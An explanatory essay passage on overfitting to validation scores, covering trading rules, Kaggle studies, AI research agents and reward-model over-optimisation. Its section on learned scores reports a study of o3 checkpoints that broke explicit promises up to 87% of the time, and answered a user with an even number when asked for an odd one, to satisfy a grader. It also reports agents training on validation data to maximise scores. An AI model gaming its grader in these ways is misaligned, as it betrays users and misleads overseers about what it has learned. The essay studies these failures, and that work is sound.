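In practice, reused test sets have done less damage than this experiment might suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two large studies from 2019. In one, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years. Models were less accurate on the new photographs, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones. In the other, Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions. Competitors could see their scores on one test set throughout, while a separate one decided the final ranking. The study found little sign of substantial overfitting.

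One proposed explanation is that competing models tend to make the same predictions on most examples, so they offer fewer independent chances to get lucky. Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods are also easy to describe. They had one AI agent improve a model using validation scores, then gave a summary of its method to a second agent that had no access to the validation data. At 38 of 41 stages, a summary of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) was enough for the second agent to match the first to within 5%. Few methods can be described that briefly, so there are few chances for one to fit the validation set by luck.

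Bertran and colleagues made the same agents overfit by letting them see the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score "at all costs". The validation result was then more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 stages. Some agents trained on the validation examples directly. A short summary couldn't pass on that advantage, so comparing the two agents caught all 38 cases, with six false alarms.

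This test wouldn't catch the parity rule, because "buy after an even close" is a very short description and anyone could use it to reproduce the backtest exactly. How much a short description limits luck depends on the amount of data. Bertran and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best. With 50 attempts, seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, their simplest formula guarantees that the final measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. For the 1,260 days of a five-year backtest, the same formula gives a margin of 9.4 points, even if the days are independent. That margin is about three times the advantage over chance of a rule that is right on 53% of days.

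Markets fare worse mainly because the real differences between trading rules are small compared with the error in measuring them. A classifier that is right on 80% of 25,000 test photographs has a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points. If the true accuracies of competing models vary by 2 points, the shrinking formula keeps 98% of a model's lead over the average, compared with 16.5% for the trading rules. The winner of an image competition is therefore probably one of the best models, even after many attempts.

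Luck still matters when the candidates are nearly equal. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2025 reanalysis of automatic tuning, in which overfitting to the validation score was common but usually mild. Occasionally, the search chose settings worse than the defaults.

### Agents that search over code

AI research agents are a closer parallel to evolved trading rules. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that write and repeatedly revise machine-learning programs for past Kaggle competitions. One agent used an evolutionary search in which a language model improved or combined the programs.

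Over a 24-hour run of an earlier agent, validation scores kept rising while test results levelled off and even fell slightly. For all the agents, choosing the final program by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. For the evolutionary agent, this closed the whole gap between the normal search and one guided by test scores from the start, because the normal search had already found good programs but the agent had submitted the wrong ones.

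Toledo and colleagues call this systematic overfitting, but 9 to 13 points is probably too high. Picking the best of many programs by test score also favours programs that were lucky on the test set, so the comparison is itself subject to the optimizer's curse.

A later system from much the same group gives a clearer account of the cause. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, first let agents split the data and grade themselves, as earlier systems had. They then fixed the split for the whole search, hid the answers, graded every program separately, and kept another set of data for the final choice. The table gives the average percentage of human competitors that each version would have beaten:

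| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents grade themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden grading | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Fixed, hidden grading, no evolution | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Choosing the final program by its search score worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on unseen data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy grading, rather than memorisation, had caused the earlier decline. When each program is graded on its own split of the data, one with an easy split gets an unearned advantage, which a common split removes because easy examples then help every program alike. They also saw bugs in the agents' own grading code give perfect scores on any data, which ruined the rest of the search.

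The last row is encouraging for evolutionary methods because, once the score was reliable, breeding from the best programs clearly beat writing each one from scratch. Trading rules are already all tested on the same days, but a shared test helps them less because different rules win and lose on different days.

Other recent results suggest moderate gaps. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 tasks and found average gaps between validation and test scores of 0.025 to 0.045. The agents improved their test scores by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, so the gaps were about 13% to 30% of the gains. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an agent reached 0.748 when it picked its next step by validation score, 0.759 when it used the test score, and 0.684 when it used neither. By comparison, the daily profit of MadEvolve's joint search fell by about half on new data.

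### When the score is learned

Developers of language models often have no exact score for a good answer, so they train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. They then use *reinforcement learning* to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements, so it also learns some patterns that are there by chance. If the longer answers in the sample happened to be the better ones, it may score answers higher for being long.

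A reward model may learn to give extra credit to long answers because of random error in its sample of human judgements. During training, developers could find this error by collecting a new sample. Once they stop updating the reward model and train a language model against it, the error becomes a consistent flaw in the scorer. Testing on new questions doesn't expose the flaw, because the reward model favours long answers there too. The score can keep rising after people have stopped finding the answers better, which researchers call *reward-model over-optimisation*. Detecting it takes fresh judgements from people, or at least from a reward model trained on a separate sample, and even those may miss a bias that all the human judges share.

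A language model can also learn about the grading process itself, which a trading rule can't. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Normally, a model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever earns a high grade behave identically, because the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate them, the researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader:

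1. They wrote documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second set with the two preferences swapped.
2. They trained one copy of the same checkpoint on each set.
3. They gave both copies tasks that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise, and compared how often each copy broke it.

A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Later checkpoints also sided with the grader more in 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a clear example, a user asked for an odd number, and the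 model gave an even one because a note in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers.

These results come from a single training run, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that developers normally add, so they don't establish how a finished product behaves. The experiment is still strong evidence that a good score can fail to show what a model has learned. More test questions from the same grader would not have distinguished the two kinds of model. The researchers had to change the grader's supposed preferences and see whether the models' behaviour changed to match.

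### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

In many machine-learning tasks, researchers can reduce the effect of luck on a score almost as far as they like by running more tests. A chess program can play another million games, and a simulated robot can try another million steps, all under the same rules. For the evolved trading rules, raising the share of the score that reflects real merit from 16.5% to 80% would require cutting the score's error from 0.45 to 0.1. That would take about 20 times as much testing as a five-year test provides. A simulator could simply repeat the test, but a market would need 100 years to produce the prices, and its patterns would have changed by then.

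Traders can also erase a profitable pattern by exploiting it, whereas a photograph of a dog keeps the same correct label however many classifiers recognise it, and a correct proof remains correct after publication. Some machine-learning systems, such as spam filters, face opponents who adapt, so their old test data loses value in much the same way.

Unlimited fresh data reduces the effect of luck, but it also lets the search run longer against the same scorer. As random error shrinks, the scorer's flaws may account for more of the difference between the top candidates. The simulated swimmers that evolved to twitch, exploiting a flaw in the simulator, would have won on a million fresh tests in it. The grader's flaws are therefore a bigger concern for someone training a model on millions of automatically graded tasks than for someone evolving trading rules on five years of prices, who has to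 worry about luck first.
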